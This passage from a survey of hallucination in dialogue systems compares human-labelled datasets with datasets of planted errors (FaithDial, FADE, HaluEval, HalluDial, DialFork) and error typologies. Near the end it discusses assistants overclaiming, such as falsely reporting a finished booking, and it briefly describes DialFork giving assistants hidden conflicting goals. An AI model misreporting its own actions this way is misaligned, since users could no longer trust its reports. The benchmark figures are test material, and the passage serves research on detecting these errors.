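Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this problem in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, where they check Wizard of Wikipedia. Their raters judged whether one could truthfully put "according to the source" in front of a reply, and only 15.6 percent of 200 human replies passed. The researchers point out that the dataset had a different objective and that its writers used the documents at their own discretion. In one example, a partner from Kentucky asks whether the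 speaker has ever been there, and the speaker answers that their parents come from the state, which no encyclopaedia passage could support.

Their figure is about half the 32.6 percent of replies that the linguists considered supported (entailment and uncooperative together). One reason may be that Rashkin and colleagues used only replies to turns containing a question mark. They did this to avoid small talk, but questions like the one about Kentucky invite personal answers. On the same test, a 2021 model designed to stay close to the source scored 92.4 percent, far higher than people did. The test measures adherence to a text, and the researchers recommend using it alongside other measures of quality.

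*DialFact* (2021), a fact-checking benchmark that draws on Wizard of Wikipedia, treats opinions separately. It first decides whether a reply contains any fact that Wikipedia could confirm or refute. Replies with only personal opinions or personal information are "non-verifiable" and always receive the label "not enough information". The audit counts "I love surfing" as a hallucination, while *DialFact* treats it only as uncheckable, though both use the same conversations.

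The argument about false experiences is strongest for statements such as "I surf", which a program cannot truthfully make. It is weaker for "surfing sounds exhilarating", which expresses a view without claiming to have surfed. Disclosure covers both kinds of statement. The crowdworkers' form listed experiences, opinions and feelings as separate types of unsupported content, but the published results combine them, so they do not show how much of the disclosure would be false if a machine wrote it.

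### Rewriting the replies

A developer may not want a system to learn these remarks. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) therefore hired crowdworkers to rewrite 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations as if the wizard were a bot. The bot had to take its information from the supplied text, phrase it conversationally, and say when the text did not contain an answer. Workers replaced unsupported content, added substance to generic replies and made uncooperative ones relevant. They had to paraphrase the source rather than copy from it.

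They changed 84.7 percent of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1 percent of the other speaker's turns, because some no longer fit the new replies. In one conversation, the other speaker had asked where the wizard likes to surf, which makes no sense once the wizard has denied surfing. The rewritten wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, sympathizes with the other speaker's fear of sharks, and describes what a surfer does. *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (Dziri, 2023) gives another example. When asked whether it has ever had a broken heart, the original wizard recalls a break-up with a girlfriend. The rewritten wizard answers that it is a machine and cannot feel pain, then uses the text to describe the condition.

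Three new workers judged 500 of the rewritten replies, and by majority vote 94.4 percent were faithful. By the project's own count, only 20.9 percent of replies in the original conversations were faithful. The rewritten replies still contain opinions where the source supports them.

The rewritten replies do not fully meet the published definition of faithfulness, which requires a reply to follow logically from some part of the supplied knowledge. A definition of surfing does not imply that the speaker is a bot, or that the speaker is sorry about anyone's fear of sharks. Yet the instructions told workers to express sympathy when the partner mentioned a very unfortunate event. In practice, the project accepted true statements about the system and some polite expressions of feeling, and removed false claims of a human life. This rule is more reasonable for an assistant, but it requires checking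 replies against facts about the system as well as the supplied knowledge.

Training on the rewritten conversations had a large effect on the models of 2022. Raters found hallucinations in 55.8 percent of replies from T5, a Google language model, when it was trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2 percent when it was trained on the rewritten ones. The average engagement score rose from 1.72 to 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 4. But raters scored engagement only for faithful replies, which excluded invented anecdotes, so the comparison does not show whether users would miss the personal remarks.

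Results on other datasets suggest that training on *FaithDial* may have some drawbacks. On TopicalChat, the T5 model trained on *FaithDial* hallucinated in 41 percent of replies, compared with 71.4 percent for one trained on TopicalChat. However, its faithful replies scored lower for cooperativeness (3.07 against 3.53) and engagement (2.20 against 2.56). On CMU-DoG, it was also slightly less cooperative, but more engaging.

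## Datasets made by planting chosen errors

For *FaithDial*, workers rewrote replies that contained unsupported content to make them faithful. Other researchers do the reverse and plant errors in good replies, either by applying a fixed rule or by instructing a language model to do it.

Planting errors saves most of the labelling, because a researcher who has replaced "Christopher Nolan" with "Steven Spielberg" already knows which words are wrong and what kind of error they are. Das and colleagues chose this method because human labelling is expensive and often inaccurate. Planting also supplies rare errors in quantity. In their human study, intrinsic-soft errors (where a similar name from inside the subgraph replaces the correct one) made up less than one percent of GPT-2's replies. Finding 1,000 of them would require labelling more than 100,000 replies, whereas their program planted 18,560.

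### Replacing names by rule

Dziri and colleagues trained the detector in Neural Path Hunter by corrupting human replies from OpenDialKG, either swapping names or exchanging roles. To swap names, a program replaces each one in a reply with another of the same type that doesn't occur in the subgraph around the topic or earlier in the conversation. This makes the error extrinsic in the graph-based sense.

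For an exchange, the program switches subject and object, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". That sentence is false because "written by" holds in only one direction. The same exchange in "Rita Wilson is married to Tom Hanks" would produce a true sentence labeled as an error. Many of the exchanged sentences are also absurd, so a detector could learn to reject the claim that a book wrote a person without consulting the graph.

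Dziri and colleagues used 60 percent extrinsic and 40 percent intrinsic corruptions, a ratio they chose rather than an estimate of how often models make each kind of error. In GPT-2's own replies, extrinsic errors were between four and nine times as common as intrinsic ones, so exchanged roles were far more common in the training data than in the model's real output. This did no obvious harm, since a detector trained on both kinds did better on real replies than detectors trained on either kind alone.

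The faithful examples in this dataset are also flawed, because they are the original human replies, and more than half of those contain unsupported names. The training data for a detector therefore includes many unsupported names labeled "faithful". Every dataset that treats raw OpenDialKG replies as correct has the same problem.

### Ranking replacements by similarity

A random replacement from the right category is often easy to spot. To choose between a close substitute, such as Spielberg, and a distant one, such as Joe Biden, a program needs a measure of how similar two entities are. Das and colleagues built one from the knowledge graph and used it to make FADE, a collection of eight datasets, one for each of their hallucination types.

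For errors from outside the subgraph, the program first gathers all the triples about each entity into a short document. It then uses the triples about the name being replaced as search queries against the other entities' documents. BM25, a standard search formula, gives a higher score to documents that share more words with the query, especially rare words. Two directors with several facts in common will therefore score higher than a director and a politician. The program skips any candidate that appears in the conversation or within one hop of the original name, and tries the next one.

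For errors from inside the subgraph, the program ranks the triples one hop from the original name. The score combines BM25 with a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

score = β × embedding similarity + (1 − β) × BM25

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. Each term receives a weight of ε / (p + ε), where p is its frequency and ε is 0.0002, to keep common terms from dominating the embeddings. A term that makes up one percent of the text gets a weight of about 0.02, while one that occurs once in 100,000 words gets about 0.95.

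The table gives the selection rule for each type and the number of replies that the program changed, out of a base of 77,430.

| Planted type | Candidates | Choice | Replies changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Names of the same type | Highest score | 12,752 |
| Extrinsic-hard | Names of the same type | Lowest score | 8,540 |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Names of a related type, such as organisations for people | Highest score | 22,858 |
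| Intrinsic-soft | Names one hop away | From the highest-scoring triple | 18,560 |
| Intrinsic-hard | Names one hop away | From the lowest-scoring triple | 18,605 |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | Names one hop away that the conversation already mentions | From the highest-scoring triple | 9,712 |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | As for extrinsic errors | Also corrupts at least half of the selected earlier turns | 8,534 |
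| History-corrupted intrinsic | As for intrinsic errors | Also corrupts at least half of the selected earlier turns | 18,597 |

These sizes depend on how often the program could find a usable name in the graph. The extrinsic-grouped set is the largest, although this type made up only about one percent of GPT-2's replies in the human study.

The sets also differ in the number of replacements per reply. In the extrinsic-hard set, 8,254 of the 8,540 changed replies (97 percent) contain multiple replacements, compared with 558 of 12,752 (4 percent) in the extrinsic-soft set. A detector therefore has more than one chance to detect an error in a typical "hard" reply but only one in a typical "soft" reply, so if it scores better on the hard set, the dissimilar names are only part of the reason.

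Das and colleagues then mixed the eight sets in different proportions. In the "balanced" mixture, half the replies are unchanged and each of the eight error types makes up 6.25 percent. Two other mixtures have more errors of one kind, extrinsic in one and intrinsic in the other. The "observed" mixture uses the average rates from the human study: 72.5 percent unchanged, 12.5 percent extrinsic-soft, 6.4 percent extrinsic-hard, and between 0.9 and 2.5 percent for each of the other six types.

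The observed mixture is the most realistic of the four, but it resembles real output only in its proportions. Those proportions are averages over four decoding settings and match none of them exactly. The program selected wrong names by search score, whereas GPT-2 generated them based on next-word probability. Like the human study it is based on, the mixture covers only wrong names.

To check the labels, Das and colleagues had crowd workers judge 600 of the planted and unchanged replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88 among the workers but 0.76 between the workers and the planted labels. The researchers considered a larger check unnecessary because their rules are deterministic. However, a deterministic rule guarantees only that a name has changed, and a reader may not consider the result an error. For instance, replacing one thriller with another in a recommendation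 can leave an acceptable reply, and recommendations are common in OpenDialKG.

### Prompting a model to write the error

A language model can alter a sentence more smoothly than a search program can. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to plant errors in three kinds of text, including 10,000 replies from OpenDialKG. For the dialogue replies, they used three error types from Das and colleagues: extrinsic-soft, extrinsic-hard and extrinsic-grouped. They left out the intrinsic types, so the benchmark does not test for misused names from the supplied facts.

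ChatGPT received the supplied knowledge, the conversation and the true reply, and instructions to write a version that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". For the soft type, it was told to "replace the true entity with a highly similar entity". The other two types called for a dissimilar entity, either of the same entity type or of a different one. The example for the soft type again replaces Nolan with Spielberg as the director of *The Dark Knight*. The reply adds that the director also made *Insomnia* and *Inception*, so the substitution makes three claims false.

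ChatGPT first wrote two false versions of each reply, one after reading all the instructions at once and one after receiving them in parts over a conversation. It then had to pick the better version. The examples in the prompt for this choice showed ChatGPT choosing a true reply over a false one. Both replies in the real pairs were false, so Li and colleagues expected ChatGPT to choose the one that looked closer to the truth. This makes the test harder, but it also means the dataset favours errors that ChatGPT found plausible.

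To test a model, Li and colleagues showed it a conversation with either the true reply or the planted one, chosen at random, and asked whether the reply contained a hallucination. The model did not see the supplied facts, so it had to use its own knowledge of the world to judge errors that had been planted against those facts. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered correctly 72.40 percent of the time, the best dialogue score among the 11 models tested, where guessing would give 50 percent. With facts retrieved from Wikipedia, it reached 73.80 percent.

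ChatGPT missed 891 planted errors, of which 465 were soft, 344 hard and 82 grouped. Li and colleagues note that more than half were soft and suggest that models lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. But the benchmark also contains far more soft errors than any other kind. The miss rates below account for this by dividing the misses of each kind by the number of planted errors of that kind shown to ChatGPT. That number is estimated as half the samples, because the test showed the planted version of a reply only about half the time.

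| Type | Samples | Shown in the test (estimate) | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | 8,330 | 4,165 | 465 | 11% |
| Extrinsic-hard | 1,196 | 598 | 344 | 58% |
| Extrinsic-grouped | 474 | 237 | 82 | 35% |

The similar names, which account for most of the misses, were the easiest to catch. The halving affects all three rows equally, so it does not change their order.

This result is strange because Joe Biden ought to be easier to reject as a film director than Steven Spielberg. Detectors trained on FADE do worst on soft errors, as expected. HaluEval's filter may explain the difference, since a dissimilar name is more likely to pass it if the reply still reads naturally, for instance as a recommendation of a different film. Another possible explanation is that some replies do not contain the type of error stated in their label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the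 generated samples need further quality control.

The accuracy score also doesn't separate missed errors from true replies wrongly called hallucinated. ChatGPT was wrong on about 2,760 of the 10,000 samples, and only 891 of those were missed errors. Most of the other 1,869 were presumably true replies that it called hallucinated. If so, it misjudged more than a third of the true replies it was shown, a much higher error rate than on the replies with planted errors.

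Later researchers have measured how often a model fails to plant the requested error. *HAD* (2025), which covers several tasks besides dialogue, used GPT-4o to write errors from definitions and three examples. Although GPT-4o is more capable than the model used to build HaluEval, only 82.3 percent of its candidates passed its own check for problems such as the wrong type of error or a wrongly marked passage.

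### Choosing error patterns for the task

HaluEval took its categories from an earlier study of GPT-2. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, argue that each application has its own characteristic errors, so people should choose the error patterns for a task before generation starts. They write a short description and one example of each pattern, and a language model then produces replies to match. Given a second prompt, a model scores the candidates from 1 to 10 for how hallucinated and how plausible they are, and the highest-scoring candidate is selected.

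They applied this method to OpenDialKG and two other conversation datasets, using six models to generate the errors. Each model turned 1,000 good replies per dataset into 3,000 bad ones, with 1,000 for each of three patterns: a wrong entity, irrelevant content and a nonsensical response.

Their example for all three patterns is a conversation about the song "Yeah 3x". The user asks what "3x" means. In the good reply, the speaker gives the singer, Chris Brown, and the year, 2010, and admits not knowing the meaning. The wrong-entity version names the basketball player LeBron James as the singer. The "irrelevant" version explains that 3x means three times in mathematics, which arguably answers the question better than the good reply. The "nonsensical" version repeats the singer and the year but leaves out the admission, so it contains no false or unsupported statement.

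Xie and colleagues say that a pattern may be any unwanted behaviour, whether or not it fits the usual definition of hallucination. This is useful to a company that wants to catch every kind of bad reply. But a score averaged over these three patterns only partly measures invented content, and it isn't comparable with a score on HaluEval, although both use OpenDialKG and the word "hallucination". The choice of patterns also affects what a detector learns. When the researchers left wrong entities out of the training data, the average F1 on that pattern in OpenDialKG fell from 0.858 to 0.451.

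Xie and colleagues also address a general weakness of planted data. If people wrote the good replies and a model wrote the bad ones, a detector can tell them apart by length or tone without checking the facts. They had a model describe the style of the good replies and instructed the generators to imitate it. In OpenDialKG, those replies are short and informal, and their writers are willing to admit ignorance. By their measures of text similarity, the resulting replies were closer to the human ones than HaluEval's were.

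Financial experts helped design the errors in the Korean financial benchmark *K-FinHallu*, drawing on failures of customer service systems already in use. For most types, a model makes a small edit to a correct reply, such as changing a number or a financial term. To plant a "false refusal", the program instead replaces a correct answer with a refusal and keeps the documents that contain the answer. To plant a "false acceptance", it keeps the answer and removes the documents that support it, so the same answer counts as faithful in one sample and as hallucinated in another. The test set contains 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated samples, and people reviewed every planted error in it.

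Other recent datasets contain planted errors that have little to do with names. *ToolCritic* (2025) is about assistants that use software tools, for example to make a reservation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted one of eight types of tool-use mistake into a randomly chosen turn of a correct conversation, with 300 conversations for each type.

In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) plant faults in how a whole conversation unfolds. Two copies of the language model Gemma 4 play a user and an assistant, and the assistant has to follow a set procedure, such as the steps for booking a flat viewing. The researchers then rerun each conversation with the same random seed, which reproduces its opening almost word for word. At a chosen turn, they give the assistant a hidden instruction to follow the wrong procedure, skip or repeat steps, pursue another goal, or serve a second goal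 that conflicts with the first. They produced 34,144 faulty conversations from 2,134 good ones by using four faults and four starting points.

Conversations here are judged against the procedure, which they can violate without containing a false statement. Some of the planted errors are still of a familiar kind. In one example, the assistant overclaims by saying that the viewing is booked before the user has said which flat to see.

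Burdisso and colleagues had 30 people check a sample of the conversations. The checkers were told which instruction the assistant had received, and they confirmed its effect in 91 percent of the faulty conversations. They placed the start of the fault at exactly the planned turn in 67 percent of cases. The planted label marks when the assistant received the instruction, but the visible error may come later or not at all.

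### Planted errors beside spontaneous ones

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) put planted and spontaneous errors in the same dataset, *HalluDial*, so the two can be compared directly. They took 18,357 turns from *FaithDial*, using its rewritten replies as faithful examples, which largely avoids unsupported human additions. GPT-4 wrote two false versions of each reply, one that contradicts the supplied text and one that adds something the text cannot confirm. Luo and colleagues call these "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations, but the usual terms are intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and both are failures of faithfulness.

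In one example, the original text says that a wider audience began to use the internet in 1995, after restrictions on commercial traffic were lifted. The contradictory version says that the public had unrestricted access in the early 1980s. The unverifiable version keeps 1995 but adds a breakthrough in optical fibres. The instructions required GPT-4 to match the original's tone and exceed its length by at most six words.

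For the spontaneous part, five language models answered the same 18,357 turns with instructions to stay within the supplied text. GPT-4 then labelled 21,706 of the 91,785 replies (24 percent) as hallucinated. Nobody chose these errors in advance, but their labels are less certain than those of the planted errors because they depend on GPT-4's judgment.

Luo and colleagues trained a detector on both parts. Its macro-F1 was 98.05 out of 100 on the planted part of the test set and 58.60 on the spontaneous part. Its accuracy on the spontaneous part was 79 percent, hardly better than the score of about 76 percent it would have got by calling every reply faithful. GPT-4o, which had no such training, showed a much smaller gap, scoring 78.75 on planted errors and 70.74 on spontaneous ones.

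Wrong labels in the spontaneous part may explain some of the trained detector's drop, but the style of the replies probably matters more. In the planted part, people wrote the faithful replies and GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so a detector could do very well just by recognising GPT-4's prose. That wouldn't work in the spontaneous part, where language models wrote all the replies.

Results outside dialogue are more encouraging. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained only on planted errors. In 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 genuine errors but also wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of the material without errors. If each review counts once, that is about 250 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, 82 percent would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of reviews with and without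 errors. Training on planted errors did carry over to real ones in this case, but a balanced test set would have greatly overstated the detector's practical value.

Planted datasets work well for measuring sensitivity to a known error, because a researcher can change one name and leave the rest of the conversation as it was. They cannot show how often a dialogue model makes that error, because the researcher or the generating program set the number. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, also notes that the distribution of errors in synthetic data comes from the procedure that created them. Xie and colleagues likewise list their equal numbers per pattern as a limitation.

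The mix of error types affects even the overall miss rate. ChatGPT missed about 18 percent of the planted errors with HaluEval's mix. At the same miss rate for each type, it would have missed 27 percent if the three types had occurred in the proportions that Das and colleagues observed in GPT-2's replies, and 34 percent if they had been equally common.

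## The same six labels applied to real and planted errors

To see how far planted errors differ from real ones, Zhang and colleagues at the customer-service software company ASAPP sorted both with the same six labels in 2024. The real errors came from a GPT-4 chatbot, and the planted ones came from FADE, HaluEval and a dataset of their own. New entities made up 5 percent of the chatbot's errors but 67.5 percent of FADE's.

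### Rewriting a chatbot's own replies

The researchers wanted to train a detector on planted errors, but they saw two weaknesses in earlier datasets. FADE and HaluEval alter replies written by people rather than by a chatbot, and both limit the errors to types chosen in advance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore started from a chatbot's replies. They gave conversations from OpenDialKG, along with the supplied triples, to a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and asked it to write the next reply. They asked for a faithful reply but described the triples only as knowledge that "can be used", which may have allowed outside information. Crowd workers rated 402 of the replies from −2 (strong hallucination) to +2 (completely factual), with no zero option. The workers found hallucinations in 183, or 46 percent.

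GPT-4 then rewrote another 2,000 replies in two ways. For the hallucinated version, it had to "edit a detail" so that the reply became inconsistent with the conversation or the supplied knowledge. It could remove, replace or add a short piece of information, but had to keep the length about the same and make the error hard to find. If a reply already contained a hallucination, GPT-4 had to produce one that was harder to detect. For the faithful version, it had to remove or replace anything that the knowledge and the conversation did not support, even common knowledge. Each rewritten reply cost less than one cent, compared with 20 cents for a human label.

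Neither prompt specifies a type of error, but the wording could influence which types appear. For example, a request for a small, subtle edit is more likely to produce a changed detail than a false report of a booking.

GPT-4 was much better at adding hallucinations to replies than at removing them. People checked 100 of the chatbot's original replies and judged 41 to be faithful. After GPT-4 rewrote them, only 5 of the intentionally hallucinated versions were faithful, but only 51 of the supposedly faithful versions were. In producing the latter, GPT-4 had repaired 11 of the 59 unfaithful replies and added a hallucination to one faithful reply. Nearly half of the examples meant to teach a detector what a faithful reply looks like therefore contained hallucinations. Across both versions, about 73 percent of the labels were correct.

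### The labels and their debt to FRANK

To compare the datasets, Zhang and colleagues defined five named patterns and a sixth label for everything else, drawing on earlier typologies such as FRANK. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) introduced FRANK in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* to classify errors in machine-written news summaries. It remains a point of reference for newer proposals such as *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026).

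FRANK treats a statement as an event or relation with participants and circumstances, and any of these parts can be wrong. One of its examples is an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Four of FRANK's seven categories are especially relevant to dialogue:

- Relation error: the verb or other link is wrong. A summary might say that the FDA rejected the vaccine.
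- Entity error: a main participant, or an attribute of one, is wrong. A summary might say that the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. Exchanged roles also belong here.
- Circumstance error: the time, place or manner is wrong. A summary might date the approval to 2014.
- Out-of-article error: the article does not contain the information. A summary might add that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine.

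The other three categories cover unclear or mistaken pronouns, false links between statements, and grammar so bad that a sentence loses its meaning.

The table paraphrases the six definitions for dialogue and gives the closest FRANK category for each. The match is only approximate.

| Label | Definition | Closest in FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | Gives an entity an attribute, or gives a known entity a new value | Entity, circumstance or out-of-article error |
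| Changed relation | Changes or misstates the relation between two entities, or exchanges their roles | Relation error; entity error for exchanged roles |
| New entity | Introduces an entity, whether or not it replaces another, and gives any information about it | Entity error for a replacement; out-of-article error otherwise |
| Overclaiming | Claims knowledge the model lacks, or commits to an action it cannot carry out | None |
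| Inference error | Makes a mistake in logic that the labels above do not cover | False link between statements, in some cases |
| None of these | Anything else | Other |

FRANK puts all unsupported additions in one category, while the dialogue scheme separates additions about known entities from those about new ones. FRANK has no equivalent of overclaiming, probably because news summaries rarely contain promises.

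The boundary between an added attribute and a new entity is unclear. In "Nolan's Inception won four Academy Awards", the awards could count as an attribute of the film or as a new entity, since the definition of "new entity" does not require the entity to replace another one. Zhang and colleagues call their definitions "rough" and give no rule for choosing between the two labels.

Labels of this kind are hard to apply consistently, even with training. Pagnoni and colleagues gave their crowd workers tutorials and a qualifying test, then had three workers judge each of 4,942 sentences. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual but only 0.39 for the type of error, although the second figure covers only sentences that all three workers considered faulty. Zhang and colleagues report agreement on whether a reply contains a hallucination, but not on the six labels, so it is unknown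 whether other raters would have found the same distribution of labels.

### How the errors divided

For each set of errors, the table shows the share of new entities, the share that fitted no named pattern, and a measure (explained below) of how much the set differs overall from the chatbot's errors.

| Errors from | New entities | No named pattern | KL divergence from the chatbot's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
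| GPT-4 chatbot | 5% | 31% | 0, by definition |
| Rewritten replies | 16% | 5% | 0.340 |
| HaluEval | 37% | 1.6% | 0.671 |
| FADE | 67.5% | 4.2% | 1.527 |

Added attributes made up 54 percent of the chatbot's errors and 53 percent of the rewritten ones.

The excess of new entities in FADE and HaluEval is too large to be sampling error. If the researchers sorted all 183 hallucinated replies in their evaluation set, the chatbot's 5 percent share of new entities is about nine replies, and the true share probably lies between 3 and 9 percent. The rewritten set comes closer, but new entities are still about three times as common in its sample of 144 errors as in the chatbot's.

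The close match on added attributes is less impressive because GPT-4 was rewriting replies that often already contained hallucinations. Some of the attributes in the rewritten set may be left over from the chatbot's original errors.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that asking for an error without specifying its type produces a broader range of errors. This is true among the named patterns, where new entities no longer dominate. But it did not reproduce the errors that are hardest to describe. Errors that fitted no named pattern made up 31 percent of the chatbot's errors and only 5 percent of the rewritten ones.

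FADE provides a partial check on the labels because its program planted errors only by replacing names, yet 32.5 percent of its errors were not labelled "new entity". For HaluEval, ChatGPT was also prompted to replace names, and 63 percent of the errors received a label other than "new entity". One likely reason is that some of the replaced "names" were years or genres, and changing "2010" to "2012" looks like a new value for a known film. A replacement taken from the conversation is not a new entity either. ChatGPT may also have failed to follow its instructions.

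The "new entity" label therefore misses some wrong names, so the chatbot's 5 percent is probably too low. If the label caught only 37 percent of wrong names, as it did in HaluEval, they would make up about 13.5 percent of the chatbot's errors (5 / 0.37). That is still much less than the 54 percent for added attributes, though the label may miss a different proportion of wrong names in real replies.

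### Measuring the difference with KL divergence

The figures in the table's last column are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one distribution departs from another. If p is a label's share in the planted dataset and q is its share among the chatbot's errors, then

KL = sum over the six labels of p × ln(p / q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if every share matches, and it rises as the shares move apart.

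For new entities in FADE, the term is 0.675 × ln(0.675 / 0.050), or about 1.76. This is more than the reported total of 1.527 because some of the other terms are negative, which happens whenever a label is less common in the planted dataset than among the real errors. For errors that fit no named pattern, the term is 0.042 × ln(0.042 / 0.310), or about −0.08, so the remaining four terms must add up to about −0.15. The term for added attributes must be negative, since they make up at most 28.3 percent of FADE's errors, against 54 percent of the chatbot's.

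New entities also contribute most to HaluEval's result. Their term is 0.370 × ln(0.370 / 0.050), or about 0.74, which is again more than the total. In the rewritten set, the term is about 0.19, more than half of the total of 0.340. The exact values depend heavily on the small share of new entities among the chatbot's errors. If that share were 9 percent instead of 5, FADE's term would drop from 1.76 to 1.36.

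The measure is much less sensitive to errors that are missing from a planted dataset. If one kind of error is underrepresented, its own term is negative, or zero if that kind is absent, and the total rises only because the other shares grow to compensate. Suppose a planted dataset contained none of the errors without a named pattern, but had the five named patterns in the right proportions to each other. Each of the five shares would be 1 / 0.69, or about 1.45, times its real value, and the KL divergence would be ln(1.45), or about 0.37. A dataset missing a category that makes up nearly a third of the chatbot's errors could score almost as well as the best one in the study.

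KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping p and q changes the result. With the real errors as p, the same dataset would have an infinite divergence, because the formula would divide 0.31 by zero. For the rewritten set, the term for errors without a named pattern would change from −0.09 to 0.31 × ln(0.31 / 0.05), or about 0.57.

The published direction helps show whether planted errors are of kinds that the chatbot makes. The reverse direction is more informative about whether a dataset covers the errors a detector will encounter in use.

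### Whether added attributes are the main problem

In this study, chatbots appeared to invent attributes much more often than they got names wrong, and the gap is wide enough to hold even if some labels are wrong. If every error without a named pattern were counted as a new entity, new entities would reach only 36 percent, well short of 54 percent.

However, the chatbot had only a few triples to work with, and unsupported claims counted as hallucinations even if they were true. GPT-4 can supply many facts about films and books that are not in the triples, so even accurate background about a director would count as an added attribute. The study does not report how many of the added attributes were false. Some of the same remarks would have been faithful if the source had been a full encyclopaedia article. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on BEGIN, which supplies longer texts,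 but did not sort its errors by pattern.

The most common errors in summaries vary with the material. When Pagnoni and colleagues applied their typology to two collections of news summaries, entity and pronoun errors were the most common in one, and out-of-article and entity errors in the other. Part of the difference arose because the second collection had only one-sentence summaries, which can't contain errors in the links between sentences. The two sets of summaries also came from partly different models.

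The contrast with the GPT-2 studies of 2021 and 2022 is equally hard to interpret, because both the model and the labels changed. Applying the six labels to GPT-2's replies would help separate the two effects.

A sample of GPT-4's replies from 2023 is also old evidence about a field in which models have improved greatly.

### Evidence from newer models and other tasks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the six-label comparison on a newer model's replies. The closest recent sources use other labels or other tasks.

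*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) provides 800 human-labelled exchanges from 400 real conversations. Its three labels show whether a reply conflicts with the user's input, the earlier context or the facts. They do not distinguish a wrong name from a wrong attribute, since either can conflict with the facts.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked the exact hallucinated words, for a total of 6,461 test examples. The tasks include question answering, summarisation and translation, but not dialogue. *SHAM-Bench* reduces the original annotations to hallucinated or not hallucinated, which makes the datasets comparable but discards their information about types of hallucination.

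Evidence from question answering suggests that language models still get names wrong. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on factual questions without supplying a source. Among the wrong answers, 34 percent confused one entity with another, 28 percent gave the wrong date, such as a date of death instead of birth, and 24 percent distorted a numerical value. Wrong dates and values would mostly count as attributes under the six labels. Their combined share of 52 percent is close to the chatbot's 54 percent, but the share of confused entities is almost seven times the chatbot's share of new entities.

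The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the question largely determines what kind of error can occur. A model asked who directed a film may give a wrong name, and one asked when the film was released may give a wrong date. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese question-answering benchmark, defines an attribute error as possible only when the question is about an attribute, and an entity error only when the correct answer is a specific entity. A benchmark's mix of errors therefore depends partly on its mix of questions.

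Real models make the plausible substitutions that planted datasets imitate. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 wrong answers from language models to Japanese knowledge questions and found many that replaced one named entity with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. The substitutions in FADE and HaluEval are realistic, though too numerous to match the GPT-4 chatbot's errors.

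Even a single model can make different kinds of errors in different subjects. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), annotators marked errors in Arabic answers from FANAR-1-9B-Instruct. Overall, 58.9 percent of the marked passages contradicted a fact and 27.4 percent were inconsistent with the context. Among those on Islamic knowledge, 60.9 percent were inconsistent with the context. A sample drawn mainly from conversations about films and books is therefore a weak guide to a chatbot's errors in banking or medicine.

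The closest recent parallel to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues is *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which applied the same labels to real errors in image captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and to planted errors. Only 8 of the real errors were about the type of scene and one was about the camera, whereas the planted set had 86 and 92. These errors were deliberately planted in larger numbers so that every type could be tested. This is a good reason to depart from the natural mix, since one example cannot show how well a detector handles a type of error. But an average over the planted set would give these rare errors far more weight than they have in real captions.

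Other developers now study real errors before deciding what to plant. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for the text part of their detection benchmark in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They used a program to find names, dates and numbers in statements that language models had generated for an earlier factuality test, then calculated how often each kind occurred in a false statement. The rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and artefacts.

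They used these results to choose three patterns for planting errors: attributing something to the wrong entity, changing a number, and inventing a plausible detail. The results are a firmer basis for this choice than intuition, but the calculation does not identify which part of a false statement is wrong. "Christopher Nolan wrote Titanic in 1997" would count against the name, the title and the date, even if a rater would correct only the name. The method also misses false statements that contain no name, date or number.

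## Claims of knowledge, experience and ability

Qiu and colleagues planted wrong entities, wrong numbers and invented details, which are mostly errors about the outside world. Few dialogue schemes have a label for false claims about the system itself, such as "I have booked your tickets." ASAPP's six labels include one, overclaiming, but it covered only 2.7 percent of the GPT-4 chatbot's errors. That chatbot mostly discussed films and books, so it had few occasions to claim that it had done anything. An assistant that takes orders or edits files has many more opportunities to make such claims.

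### Four errors under one name

The word "overclaiming" covers at least four errors, and a rater needs different evidence for each.

| False claim of | Example | What a rater has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "I know the late showing is nearly empty." | What information the system had |
| Human experience | "I saw Inception at the cinema in 2010." | What kind of thing the speaker is |
| Ability | "I can book tickets for you." | The system's tools and permissions |
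| Completed action | "I have booked your tickets." | The record of what the system did |

The ASAPP definition covers claims to knowledge the model lacks and commitments it cannot carry out, but it does not mention human experience. A false report of a finished booking fits the part about commitments only loosely, since it describes a past action and does not promise a future one.

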